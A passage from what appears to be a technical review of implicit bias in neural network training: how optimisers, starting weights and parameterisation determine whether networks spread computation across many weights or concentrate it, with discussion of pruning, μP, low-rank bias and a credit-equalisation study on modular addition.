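We can also keep the plain weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and change the rule for updating them. Steepest descent takes the step that lowers the loss fastest among all steps of a given length, so the step depends on the norm used to measure length. Under the L2 norm, steepest descent is ordinary gradient descent. Under the L1 norm, it changes only the weight with the largest gradient, which is a form of coordinate descent. If length means the largest change in any single weight, it changes every weight by the same amount.

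| Steepest descent under | Change at each step | End point | Effective number of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | First weight only | 1, 0 | 1 |
| L2 norm | In proportion to the gradient | 0.8, 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Largest single change | Both weights equally | 0.667, 0.667 | 2 |

In all three cases, training ends at the fitting pair with the smallest value of the relevant norm. The calculation is this simple only because there is one training example, so the gradient never changes direction. Adam's first step also moves every weight by about the same amount, but its later steps depend on past gradients.

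A similar result holds in classification, where the usual losses approach zero only as the weights grow without limit, so training selects a direction for the weights rather than a fixed point. According to *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018), gradient descent on a linear classifier converges to the direction with the largest L2 margin, while coordinate descent converges to the one with the largest L1 margin. Minimising the L2 or L1 norm, while requiring a score of at least 1 in favour of the right class on every example, gives these directions. If the two-feature example is a classification task, they are the directions of (0.8, 0.4) for the L2 norm and (1, 0) for the L1 norm.

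Smaller changes to the optimiser can also change which solution training reaches. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* finds that the step size affects the solution under natural gradient descent, a method that rescales the gradient. Vardi reports that in diagonal networks, adding random noise to the labels at each step of SGD pushes training towards sparse solutions even when the starting weights are large, and that a large step size can lead to the solution with the smallest L1 norm on data where a small step size leads to the one with the smallest L2 norm.

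### Fully connected, diagonal and convolutional networks

Gunasekar and colleagues compared linear networks that can all compute exactly the same functions, namely every weighted sum of the inputs. The networks differ only in how their parameters combine to form those sums. If gradient descent on a classification loss drives the loss to zero, the parameters approach a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for the smallest sum of squared parameters, given the required scores. The question is then how cheaply each network can produce a given set of weights $w$. For $L$ layers, the lowest possible sums of squares are

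$$\text{fully connected: } L\,\Big(\sum_i w_i^2\Big)^{1/L} \qquad\qquad \text{diagonal: } L\sum_i |w_i|^{2/L}$$

The costs of the two solutions from the example show how the mapping changes the preference.

| Network | Cost of (1, 0) | Cost of (0.8, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 2 layers | 2 | 1.79 |
| Fully connected, 3 layers | 3 | 2.78 |
| Diagonal, 2 layers | 2 | 2.40 |
| Diagonal, 3 layers | 3 | 4.21 |

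Fully connected networks of any depth favour the solution that uses both features, while diagonal networks favour the one-feature solution. In diagonal networks, the difference in penalty between the two solutions grows with depth.

Linear convolutional networks behave like diagonal networks in the frequency domain. Gunasekar and colleagues describe the weights as a sum of waves and show that training favours weights made from few waves. But a single wave usually has nonzero values at almost every input position, so a solution can use few frequencies and still be spread over the inputs. Whether training has concentrated a solution depends on whether we count frequencies or input positions. Their proof covers networks with a single output and filters as wide as the whole input, whereas real convolutional networks use much narrower filters. It also assumes that the loss reaches zero and that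 the weights and gradients settle into a direction. Yun and colleagues remove some of these assumptions.

Results for fully connected networks also show that small starting weights do not always produce sparse solutions. In regression, Azulay and colleagues prove that training a two-layer fully connected linear network leads to the solution with the smallest L2 norm as the starting weights shrink to zero, and Yun and colleagues extend this to deeper networks. In a two-layer diagonal network, the same limit leads to the solution with the smallest L1 norm.

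### From features to hidden units

An L1 or L2 preference among input weights indicates which features the function relies on. A short calculation shows that this does not determine how many of the internal weights or units take part.

Consider a two-layer fully connected linear network trained by gradient flow on one example $x$. Let $v_h$ be the outgoing weight of hidden unit $h$, and let $c_h$ be the component of its incoming weights in the direction of $x$. The two drive each other's growth:

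$$\frac{dv_h}{dt} = r\lVert x\rVert\, c_h, \qquad \frac{dc_h}{dt} = r\lVert x\rVert\, v_h$$

The sum $v_h + c_h$ grows by the same factor in every unit, and the difference $v_h - c_h$ shrinks by the same factor. When training starts from tiny values, $v_h$ and $c_h$ therefore end up nearly equal and proportional to $v_h(0) + c_h(0)$. The final relative sizes of the units depend only on their random starting values.

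If those values are normally distributed, the participation ratio of the outgoing weights in a wide layer is close to $2/\pi$, or about 0.64, so a layer of 1,000 units has an effective count of about 637. The ratio is about one third if it is calculated from each unit's contribution to the output instead. When the starting weights are very large, the outgoing weights hardly move, so their ratio stays at its initial value of about 0.64.

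Small starting weights leave this hidden layer spread out, although they concentrate the difference-of-squares model on one feature. In the difference-of-squares model, each parameter receives a signal from its own feature, and the parameter with the stronger signal comes to dominate. The hidden units all receive the same signal, so none can increase its initial advantage over the others. Training therefore preserved the spread that was already in their random starting weights.

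Gradient descent alone therefore favours neither spread nor concentrated solutions. The outcome depends on the combination of optimiser, starting weights and parameter mapping, and on whether we measure features, weights or units. The bias that Schoots and colleagues hypothesise, towards using a large portion of the parameters, cannot follow from gradient descent alone, but it could still be common under the combinations that engineers normally use.

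### Where the proofs stop

Exact penalties of this kind are known almost only for linear models. Vardi reports that for a single ReLU neuron trained on the squared error, no non-trivial function of the weights describes which solution gradient flow selects, but that solution's L2 norm is at most twice the smallest norm that fits the data. Azulay and colleagues found an explicit penalty for one hidden neuron with leaky ReLU, which lets through a fraction of each negative sum instead of setting it to zero.

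The method does not work even for some linear networks. The weights of a linear network with many outputs form a matrix, and training it on incomplete data is called matrix factorisation. Researchers conjectured that gradient flow from small starting weights would minimise the nuclear norm, a matrix version of the L1 norm. Later work refuted this, and Vardi describes the bias as a heuristic preference for low-rank matrices. In two-layer ReLU networks, however, training on the squared error does not in general minimise the rank of the weight matrices.

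The broadest theorem for non-linear networks concerns classification by ReLU networks without skip connections and mostly without bias terms, so it excludes residual networks. If such a network reaches a low enough loss and gradient flow continues indefinitely, its parameters approach a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising the sum of squared parameters while producing the required scores. This solution may not be a true minimum, and even a true minimum would not settle whether weights go unused, because the padded network and the suitably rescaled doubled network have the same sum of squares.

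The theorem also describes a limit that ordinary training may never approach. Even for a linear classifier, the distance from the best direction generally shrinks only in proportion to $1/\log T$ after $T$ steps. Vardi cites work on diagonal networks in which large starting weights still produced the L2 preference instead of the sparse one when training stopped at a loss of $10^{-10}$. Schoots and colleagues stopped training their MNIST networks at a far higher loss, so results about the limit provide little evidence about those networks.

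### Estimating penalties in real networks

Where no one can derive the penalty, it may be possible to estimate it from a trained network. Rudoler and colleagues start from the observation that training often stops where the gradient of the loss is not zero. If the final weights also minimise the loss plus some hidden penalty $\mathcal{R}$, the two gradients must cancel:

$$\nabla \mathcal{R}(\hat\theta) = -\nabla L(\hat\theta)$$

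The right-hand side can be measured. Rudoler and colleagues choose a form for the penalty, such as $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights, and find the $\lambda$ that brings the two sides closest together.

They first tested the method on deep ReLU networks trained with explicit L1 and L2 penalties of known strength. It recovered both strengths accurately except when the penalties were very weak or very strong. They also applied it to least-squares regression with ten features, where theory predicts that stopping early acts like a quadratic penalty with 55 coefficients. One trained model gives only ten equations, so they combined models trained on ten separate datasets and recovered the predicted penalty. With a single model, they could fit only ten coefficients. The resulting penalty differed from the predicted one, but retraining with it produced the same weights, so reproducing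 a solution does not prove that an estimated penalty is correct.

The results were much less clear for dropout in networks trained on MNIST. An L2 penalty explained only a small part of the remaining gradient. Rudoler and colleagues also replaced dropout with the fitted penalty and retrained the networks from the same starting weights. The retrained networks did not match the original test performance, so dropout evidently does more than shrink all the weights.

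Rudoler and colleagues' method can detect influences that pull training away from the loss gradient, such as dropout or early stopping, but not a preference that comes from the starting weights and the parameter mapping. This limitation matters for over-parameterised networks. In the two-feature example, the loss gradient is zero at both (0.8, 0.4) and (1, 0), so the estimated penalty would be zero at both, even though training has selected between them. Comparing each update during training with the gradient at that point would not help, because plain gradient descent follows its gradient exactly. To detect such a preference, researchers have to change the starting weights or the mapping and compare the solutions that training reaches.

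## When wide networks spread a computation and when they concentrate it

No general formula predicts which solution a nonlinear network will reach. Very wide networks are easier to analyse, because a sum over many units behaves like an average. The solution they reach depends on how the starting weights and the step size change as the network gets wider.

### Lazy training

Suppose a network has two hidden layers of $n$ ReLU units each, He initialisation, and a step size proportional to $1/n$. A unit that sums $n$ inputs has starting weights of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which keeps the size of the sum the same at every width.

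The gradient of an output weight is the activity of its unit, which is about 1 at any width, so each step changes the weight by about $1/n$. There are $n$ output weights, so together they change the output by about 1. For a weight between the hidden layers, the gradient also contains a factor of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ from the output weights, so the weight changes by about $n^{-3/2}$. The same factor applies in the first layer, where the starting weights don't shrink because the number of inputs is fixed. The table leaves out constants that don't depend on $n$.

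| Weights | Starting size | Change per step | Relative change | Fall in relative change from n = 100 to n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to first hidden layer | $1$ | $n^{-3/2}$ | $n^{-3/2}$ | 1,000-fold |
| Between hidden layers | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-3/2}$ | $n^{-1}$ | 100-fold |
| Hidden layer to output | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-1}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | 10-fold |

This is the lazy regime. Each weight barely moves, but there are so many weights that the output still changes as much as the task requires. Because the changes are small, the trained network is close to a linear function of them:

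$$f(x) \approx f_0(x) + \sum_k \frac{\partial f_0(x)}{\partial \theta_k}\,\big(\theta_k - \theta_k(0)\big)$$

Here $f_0$ is the network before training. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a gradient step on one example changes the output on another, and in this limit it stays constant during training. As in linear models, gradient descent on the squared error then finds the solution that fits the training data with the smallest L2 change in the weights, which spreads the change over many of them.

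In a network with one hidden layer, nearly all of this learning occurs in the output weights. With one training example, each output weight changes in proportion to its unit's activity. If the incoming weights are normally distributed, half of the units are inactive, and the participation ratio of the changes is $1/\pi$, or about 0.32. The effective count is therefore about 318 in a layer of 1,000 units and 3,183 in a layer of 10,000.

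A wider network learns nearly the same function with more units. Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, study a network with one input and one hidden layer of $n$ ReLU units. After a straight-line adjustment to the data, the trained function lies within about $n^{-1/2}$ of a smooth curve that depends only on the data, the initial function and the distribution of the starting weights. If that distribution is uniform, training adds a cubic spline to the initial function.

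In a lazy network, the weights' starting sizes mostly determine which ones are pruned. Removing the smallest half of the output weights deletes about half of the learned change, because a weight's starting size is unrelated to its unit's activity. It also deletes part of the initial function, since the smallest half of normally distributed weights has about 7% of the sum of squares. Both shares are the same at every width, so density should be constant across widths even though training has hardly changed which weights are small. Schoots and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation with their overlap tables. It fits the reading of those tables in which 97% of the small first-layer weights in the widest MLPs stayed small.

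### The mean-field limit and constant density

Units can change substantially at any width if each one contributes $1/n$ of the output:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i \max(0,\; u_i \cdot x)$$

In this mean-field scaling, $a_i$ and $u_i$ start at sizes that don't depend on $n$, and the step size is large enough for them to move by amounts that don't depend on $n$ either. *Feature Learning in Wide Neural Networks under μP* (2026) treats this as the two-layer form of the maximal update parameterisation, or μP. In general, μP scales each layer's starting weights and step size so that its features change by the same amount at every width.

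Each unit's gradient depends on the other units only through the network's residual. All units therefore follow the same equation from different random starts. In a wide layer, the average that determines the residual is close to its expected value, so the units behave like independent draws from a single distribution, which changes during training but does not depend on width.

We can now predict what pruning will do. If we remove the share $s$ of units with the smallest $|a_i|$, the output approaches

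$$f_s(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,a \max(0,\; u \cdot x)\;;\; |a| > q_s\,\big]$$

where $q_s$ is the size below which a share $s$ of the units falls, and only units above that size count towards the expectation. Since $n$ does not appear, the curve of accuracy against the share removed should be the same at every width, apart from random variation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Density is then constant and the growth exponent is 1.

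Suppose the units' contributions to an output follow an exponential distribution. Removing the smallest contributors, about 30% of the units, lowers the output by 5% and leaves a core of about 701 units in a layer of 1,000, or 7,010 in a layer of 10,000.

The predicted share is constant but need not be large. If training leaves nine units in ten idle, the same calculation gives a low density at every width. The prediction fails if a small sample of the units would always favour the right label. Errors would then come only from random variation, so the number of units needed would stay roughly constant as width grows and density would fall towards zero, as with the clones in networks trained with weight decay.

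### Do networks of different widths learn alike?

The assumption that units follow a common distribution has direct support. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) trained networks of different widths under μP, mostly without repeating data. Residual networks trained on CIFAR-5m (5 million small images) had nearly the same loss throughout training at widths of 128 filters and above. On ImageNet, losses were close to consistent at widths near 512 for four passes through the data. For transformers trained on Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia text), consistency required widths of around 4,000.

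Besides reaching similar losses, wide networks gave similar scores to the same test examples, and the similarities between their internal responses to different inputs also converged. In residual networks trained on CIFAR-5m, the inputs to the units' activation functions started out normally distributed. Training changed this distribution, but the result was very similar across widths, as the mean-field limit predicts. This measurement concerns activity, so it does not show how evenly the outgoing weights are spread across units or how many weights could be removed.

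Agreement between narrow and wide networks weakened later in training on the harder tasks, as the narrow networks fell behind. Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks did not close the gap, so random variation between runs could not fully explain it. Vyas and colleagues also trained networks on many passes through the same 200,000 images. Test performance still converged with width, but training loss did not, even in the widest networks.

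Later tests support parts of this picture. *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024) also found that loss curves approached each other as width grew, and did so at smaller widths when feature learning was stronger. *Extending μP* (2026) found, under several optimisers, that the average size of features grew with width under standard scaling but levelled off under μP once the networks were wide enough. These tests measured loss and feature size, so they would not detect a change in the share of weights in use.

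In networks with more layers, the choice of scaling affects whether features change during training and whether they stay varied. *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025) reports that features stay essentially at their random initial values in the limits of standard and NTK scaling. In its experiments, mean-field scaling led to collapsed features, whereas μP preserved varied ones. Applying a factor of $1/n$ throughout a deep network is therefore not equivalent to μP.

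### Where the pruning experiments depart from the theory

Schoots and colleagues used Glorot and He starting weights instead of mean-field scaling. Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* that such networks can be lazy or learn features at large width, depending on the step size and the loss. In the usual theory, a step size proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is the width, leads to lazy training and a larger one leads to divergence. Yet the best step sizes often shrink only as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

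Haas and colleagues attribute this to the cross-entropy loss, which most classifiers use. It converts the class scores to probabilities between 0 and 1, so very large scores don't produce very large gradients. They prove that with a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, the scores grow with width but hidden layers keep learning features. With the squared error, the growing scores make training unstable. Wide classifiers that learn features this way do not have the common limiting output that the mean-field argument requires.

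The pruning experiments also used small networks. The widest ResNets had 32 filters per layer, well below the 128 at which Vyas and colleagues' ResNets became consistent on a related task. Vyas and colleagues compared networks of different widths after the same amount of training, while Schoots and colleagues stopped their MLPs at the same loss, which can take a different number of steps at each width.

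The ResNets' density is nearly constant, which is consistent with both limits, so we cannot use it to determine whether those networks were lazy. The MLPs' density falls as width grows, which matches neither limit unless the networks were still approaching one. A curve that approaches a positive limit with a correction proportional to the inverse square root of width, fitted through the narrowest and widest MLPs, misses the other three measurements by 3 to 5 percentage points. A power law fitted through the same two MLPs misses them by about 1 percentage point or less. This favours a continuing decline, but with only five widths we cannot rule out a slower approach to a limit.

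In *The Graphon Limit Hypothesis*, Pham, Ta and colleagues (2025) pruned networks of 100 to 2,000 units per layer before training. For each pruning method, the pattern of remaining connections settled into a characteristic form as width grew. They chose in advance to remove 70%, 80% or 90% of the weights, so their results do not show that trained networks have a constant density. Applying the same analysis to networks pruned after training, each to the point where it fails, would test whether they do.

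### Splitting a unit at no cost in L2 norm

The smallest L2 change favours spreading in the lazy regime because the model is linear in its weight changes. A penalty on the squared weights of a ReLU network does not, as the tie between the padded network and the rescaled doubled network showed. The tie holds for any number of copies. If we replace a unit with incoming weights $u$ and outgoing weight $v$ by $k$ copies, and divide the incoming and outgoing weights of each copy by $\sqrt{k}$, the output does not change:

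$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{v}{\sqrt{k}} \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{u}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot x\right) = v\max(0,\; u\cdot x)$$

Neither does the sum of the squared weights:

$$k\left(\frac{\lVert u\rVert^2}{k} + \frac{v^2}{k}\right) = \lVert u\rVert^2 + v^2$$

Unequal splits also leave the sum of squared weights unchanged if we multiply both weights of copy $j$ by $\sqrt{c_j}$, with the $c_j$ adding up to 1. The L2 norm is therefore the same whether one unit does the computation or a thousand units share it. An L1 penalty on the individual weights would be lower for the single unit, because splitting it into $k$ equal copies multiplies the penalty by $\sqrt{k}$.

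Penalising the L2 norm can still reduce the number of different kinds of unit. Jin and Montúfar cite a result by Savarese and colleagues that, in infinitely wide networks with one input, the L2 norm of the weights controls the total absolute curvature of the function. A ReLU unit puts a kink in the function, and several units can share a kink at the same point without a larger L2 norm than one unit would need. Weight decay can therefore reduce the number of distinct kinks while many units share each one.

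With two hidden layers, the L2 norm can even be lower for a network with more connections. A chain of three weights of size 1 has a sum of squares of 3. If we put two units in each hidden layer and connect every unit to every unit in the next layer, we can get the same output with four outer weights of $1/\sqrt{2}$ and four middle weights of ½. The sum of squares for these eight weights is still 3. Two separate chains that each produce half the output use only six weights, but their lowest possible sum is about 3.78. A penalty on squared weights therefore favours the dense network over the two separate chains, but not over the single chain.

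### Small starting weights and saddle points

Training from very small weights can concentrate a computation by reducing the number of directions in which the units' incoming weights point, or by reducing the number of units that contribute to the network's output.

When all the weights are close to zero, the output is too, so the residual is nearly equal to the target. Every unit in the first hidden layer then gets its learning signal from the same inputs and targets, and many units turn towards the same few directions before the loss has fallen much, which is called condensation. Jin and Montúfar report a theoretical result by Maennel and colleagues (2018) that, in networks with one hidden layer, these directions depend on the training data and not on the size of the network. Widening such a network adds units to the existing directions, so the computation stays simple while many units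 share it.

Concentration on a few units is easier to obtain with more layers. Consider separate chains of $L$ equal weights, each of size $w$. The gradient of each weight is proportional to the product of the others, so

$$\frac{dw}{dt} \propto w^{L-1}$$

With two layers, a weight $w$ grows at a rate proportional to $w$, so two chains whose weights start at 0.010 and 0.009 keep that ratio. With three layers, the rate is proportional to $w^2$. When the larger weight reaches 1, the smaller one is only about 0.08, and its chain contributes less than a thousandth as much to the output. If both weights start ten times smaller, the smaller one is only about 0.009 at that point. If they start at 0.5 and 0.45, it is 0.82. Small starting weights therefore allow a three-layer chain with a slight early advantage to dominate almost completely. Units in a fully connected network share weights with one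 another, so this calculation is only a guide to their behavior.

*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (Kumar and Haupt, 2025) describes a similar process in fully connected networks. It analyses homogeneous networks, such as ReLU networks without bias terms, in which multiplying all the weights by a positive constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Early in training the weights stay small but settle into a direction, and the sizes of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights become proportional. If one set goes to zero, the other must too, and in experiments both sets ended up near zero for many neurons.

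The network then approaches a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some directions still lead downhill. A few neurons are active there and the rest are close to zero. The loss stays nearly flat until some of the inactive neurons grow, then drops sharply as the network moves to another saddle point. If this saddle-to-saddle learning fits the data before all the neurons are active, the rest stay unused.

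Kumar and Haupt prove that, near saddle points of this type, the small weights stay small for a long time and converge in direction. Their account of what happens after the network leaves a saddle point is empirical, and a proof covering all of training in deep networks remains an open problem. They also used the idea to build a training algorithm, which starts with one neuron per layer, trains the network, adds a neuron and trains again.

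### Noise from small batches

The randomness of SGD can also push a unit's weights towards zero. If a ReLU unit without a bias has incoming and outgoing weights of zero, its gradient is zero on every example, so random batches cannot move it. Near zero, both the gradient and its noise are proportional to the size of the weights.

Each step therefore multiplies the unit's weights by a random factor. Suppose the factor is 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. A typical unit then shrinks even though the average factor is 1.05, because one step of each kind multiplies the weights by 0.9. After 100 steps, the unit is about half a percent of its starting size. Real steps are much smaller, but a unit still tends to shrink if the noise is strong enough compared with its average rate of growth.

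Identical units also stay identical when trained on random batches, so SGD noise can favour a simpler network either by leaving units idle or by letting several units compute the same thing. Liang and colleagues observed a collapse in effective width that fits the second pattern, but they also used weight decay. Researchers could separate the effects of SGD noise and weight decay by varying the batch size without weight decay and counting both the idle units and the distinct directions.

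### Dense matrices with low rank

A matrix with no zero entries can still compute something very simple. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of ones has a million nonzero entries but rank one, because every row is the same. It adds up its inputs and sends the total to every output. The identity matrix of the same size has full rank with just 1,000 nonzero entries, because it passes on every input separately.

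Specifying an $n$ by $n$ matrix of rank $r$ takes at most $2nr$ numbers. If $r$ stays at 10 while $n$ grows from 1,000 to 10,000, the matrix goes from a million entries to 100 million, but this upper bound grows only from 20,000 to 200,000. Deleting entries can even raise the rank. Setting every entry above the diagonal of an all-ones matrix to zero removes about half of its nonzero entries but raises its rank from 1 to $n$. A network can therefore have a large core after magnitude pruning even if its computation is simple.

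Gradient training produces dense changes of low rank. For one training example, the gradient of a weight is the activity of the sending unit times the error signal of the receiving unit, so the update to the weight matrix has rank one. If half the units in each of two layers of 1,000 are active, a single example changes about 250,000 of the weights connecting the layers. A batch of 32 examples produces an update of rank 32 at most, but if the examples activate units independently, only about one weight in 10,000 stays the same. Gradient descent therefore spreads even a simple change over most of the weights, though many of the changes may be too small to matter.

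Depth adds its own preference for low rank. Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, measured this with effective rank. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches its inputs along its main directions. If $\bar\sigma_i$ is the share of the $i$-th singular value in their sum, the effective rank is

$$\rho = -\sum_i \bar\sigma_i \log \bar\sigma_i$$

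The exponential of $\rho$ gives an approximate number of directions. It is 4 for four equal singular values and about 1.2 when their shares are 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%.

Huh and colleagues measured the effective rank of a matrix of similarities between a network's responses to different inputs. In 4,096 random draws of the weights, deeper networks tended to have lower effective rank before any training. After training to zero error, the effective rank still depended on depth. Deeper linear networks also showed the bias towards low rank under several other optimisers and under random search, which does not use gradients. Huh and colleagues conjecture that low-rank solutions occupy a larger share of the parameter space in deeper networks. If so, this bias comes from how parameters map to functions and does not require gradient descent.

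The bias can be a disadvantage. On linear regression tasks of ranks up to 64, shallow ReLU networks reached zero training loss, but the loss rose as both depth and task rank increased. Huh and colleagues tried many training settings but could not rule out that a better optimiser would have succeeded.

In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) describes the effective rank of weight matrices falling during training in image, speech and language networks. The thesis links changes in singular values and vectors to memorisation, regularisation and lottery tickets, which are sparse subnetworks that can match the original network when trained on their own. According to Yunis, lottery tickets preserve the top singular vectors of the final network, which suggests that a sparse selection of weights can retain the main directions of a dense matrix.

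### Compression bounds for wide networks

If every weight in a wide layer contributes little, most of them can be removed if the rest compensate. *Theoretical Compression Bounds for Wide Multilayer Perceptrons* (El Cheairi, Gamarnik and Mazumder, 2025) uses this idea to prove that sufficiently wide layers of certain shapes can be pruned to any fixed share $p$ without retraining, apart from a margin of about 1% of the weights.

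Their method replaces a weight $w$ with $w/p$ with probability $p$ and with zero otherwise. The average value is still $w$, so the deletions do not shift the output on average. At each step, the method chooses the weight whose replacement has the least effect on the loss. A simplified version that treats all weights alike shows why width helps. If a unit has $n$ inputs $x_j$ and no weight is larger than $c/\sqrt{n}$, the variance that pruning adds to its sum is

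$$\frac{1-p}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j^2x_j^2 \;\le\; \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{c^2}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j^2$$

For inputs of fixed total size, the error falls as $1/n$. These errors add up across a layer's outputs, so the theorem requires either far more inputs than outputs or a wide layer followed by a much narrower one. In the MLPs that Schoots and colleagues pruned, widening the network brings the middle set of weights closer to meeting the second condition, because the next layer always has ten outputs. The theorem would also require a smooth activation function there instead of ReLU.

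The guarantee is loose for real networks. Its error bound contains a factor of $c_1^{2m}$, where $m$ is the number of layers and $c_1$ is the largest factor by which any layer can stretch its input. For the fully connected layers of TinyBERT, a small language model, El Cheairi and colleagues measured a $c_1$ of about 5.5, which makes the factor about 915 with only two layers. Their simulations gave more direct evidence. When the share of remaining weights was held fixed, the pruning error fell as the networks got wider.

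This result is consistent with a constant density under ordinary magnitude pruning, which does not scale up the remaining weights to compensate for the deleted ones. In the mean-field limit, a fixed number of randomly chosen units, suitably rescaled, would approximate the output equally well at any width. A wide layer that spreads its computation thinly is therefore highly compressible, even if every weight contributes. Repeating the pruning experiment with rescaled weights would show how much of the measured density is due to the lack of rescaling.

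## How the learning rule sets the number of working neurons

Two networks with the same width, starting weights and training data can end up with very different numbers of working neurons if their learning rules differ. A learning rule combines a method for computing each neuron's learning signal with an optimiser that turns those signals into weight changes. In a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, Sager and colleagues varied the learning rule in networks small enough to check which algorithm each one had learned.

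### Adding numbers on a circle

The main task is addition modulo 31, in which sums wrap around at 31, so 20 + 15 gives 4. There are 961 pairs of numbers, and Sager and colleagues held back 40% of them for testing. Their standard network has two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units and learns with Adam and weight decay.

Networks often grok on tasks like this one, meaning that they fit the training pairs early, fail on new pairs for a long time and then improve abruptly. Sager and colleagues count a run as grokking if test accuracy first passes 95% at least 500 epochs after the network has fitted every training pair.

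The networks that grok represent each number as an angle on a circle, at several frequencies $k$, and add the angles. For inputs $a$ and $b$, the score of a candidate answer $c$ is roughly proportional to

$$\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{31}\right)$$

Every cosine equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer, so that answer gets the highest score. Sager and colleagues found this computation under every learning rule that led to grokking. Formulas of this type explain only 57% of the variation in the standard network's scores, but the fitted formula alone gives the right answer for every held-out pair.

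In *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025), other researchers also found that different networks learned the same features but encoded them differently. They compared networks that grok with networks that learn steadily, changing only the scale of the starting weights.

### Giving every neuron the same credit

A neuron's credit is the size of the learning signal it receives, measured as the norm of the gradient of its incoming weights. Some neurons normally get much more credit than others. Sager and colleagues evened it out in the first hidden layer before passing the gradients to Adam. If $g_j$ is the gradient for neuron $j$ and $\bar g$ is the average credit in the layer, the new gradient is

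$$\tilde g_j = \frac{g_j}{\lVert g_j\rVert}\Big((1-\beta)\lVert g_j\rVert + \beta\,\bar g\Big)$$

With $\beta = 0$ the gradient is unchanged, and with $\beta = 1$ every neuron gets the same credit. Each neuron's gradient keeps its direction, so a small enough step along the new gradient still lowers the loss.

Equal credit raised the effective neuron count, computed from the outgoing weights, from about 154 to 254 out of 256. About 84 neurons were nearly unused in the standard network, meaning their outgoing norm was less than a tenth of the layer's average, compared with none under equal credit. The participation ratio also rose, from 0.34 to 0.81 when based on activity and from 0.42 to 0.80 when based on deletions, so the change is more than a rescaling of weights.

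Test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%, or from about one error to about nine on the 384 held-out pairs. At a width of 2,048 both networks reached 99.8%, so spreading the computation does not necessarily reduce accuracy. The norm of all the weights was almost the same in the two width-256 networks, at 26.1 and 26.7. This fits the earlier calculation that a penalty on squared weights does not depend on how the computation is divided among copies of a unit.

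### When the neurons drop out

Before training, all the neurons have similar outgoing norms, because each norm combines 256 random weights and the differences average out. The layer's participation ratio is therefore about 0.998. The ratio was still at least 0.997 when the standard network first fitted the training pairs, by epoch 100. It had fallen to between 0.59 and 0.67 by the time the network generalised, between epochs 1,250 and 1,500, and it changed by at most 0.05 afterwards. The memorising network's even spread was thus left over from its starting weights, and training reduced it while the general solution formed.

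The concentrated solution is stable under its own learning rule, with a ratio of 0.605 after 200,000 epochs. When Sager and colleagues switched a grokked network to equal credit, its ratio passed 0.95 within 300 epochs. When they switched a spread network to ordinary credit, its ratio fell from 0.99 to 0.72 over 30,000 epochs and was still falling when the run ended.

Credit and outgoing weights influence each other, because a neuron with small outgoing weights receives a smaller error signal. A correlation between them would therefore be weak evidence that credit determines which neurons stay in use. Sager and colleagues instead assigned unequal amounts of credit to neurons at random and kept the assignment fixed throughout training. The neurons' final participation ratio followed the one imposed on their credit. When they reshuffled the standard network's credit among the neurons at every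 step, the ratio ended at 0.992. Activity apparently becomes concentrated in fewer neurons only if the same neurons receive little credit for a long time.

Sager and colleagues also analyse a simplified linear network. Under ordinary gradient descent, it behaves like the earlier example of two identical features, where starting values of 0.01 and 0.02 led to a split of 20% and 80%. With equal credit, all the weights grow by the same amount instead of the same factor, and the same starting values lead to a split of about 49% and 51%. The model explains why equal credit spreads a computation, but not why the standard network becomes concentrated.

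### Credit against weight decay

Weight decay is the missing part of the explanation. Coupled weight decay adds a term proportional to the weight to the loss gradient, and the optimiser receives the sum. Decoupled weight decay shrinks the weights in a separate step, so the optimiser receives only the loss gradient. AdamW is Adam with decoupled weight decay.

Suppose two neurons each have an incoming weight of 1, the decay strength is 0.001 and the step size is 0.001. The loss gradient pushes the first weight up with a strength of 0.01 and the second with 0.0001, while decay pulls both down with 0.001.

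| | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient and decay combined | 0.009 up | 0.0009 down |
| Change per step, plain gradient descent | 0.000009 up | 0.0000009 down |
| Change per step, Adam with coupled decay | about 0.001 up | about 0.001 down |
| Change per step, AdamW | about 0.001 up | about 0.001 up |

Adam with coupled decay adds the decay term to the gradient and rescales the sum to a standard size, so the second weight shrinks about a thousand times faster than under plain gradient descent. If its gradient stayed the same, the weight would settle at 0.1, where gradient and decay balance, but the gradient usually falls as the neuron's outgoing weights shrink. AdamW rescales the gradient before applying decay, so even a weight with a small gradient gets a full-sized step upwards.

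Sager and colleagues conclude that a neuron stays in use when its credit is large relative to the part of its update that doesn't come from the gradient. They tested this by changing the two parts separately. When they left the gradients alone and adjusted each neuron's decay to match its credit, the participation ratio was 0.993, the same as with equal credit. When they equalised credit but scaled each neuron's decay by the same factor, the ratio was 0.574, slightly below the standard network's. They ran the same tests on two other terms that can outweigh a neuron's credit.

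| Competing term | Standard training | Equal credit | Only the competing term adjusted | Equal credit, same ratio as before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled weight decay | 0.606 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.574 |
| Adam's ε | 0.609 | 0.994 | 0.981 | 0.818 |
| Decay of a per-neuron gain | 0.366 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.343 |

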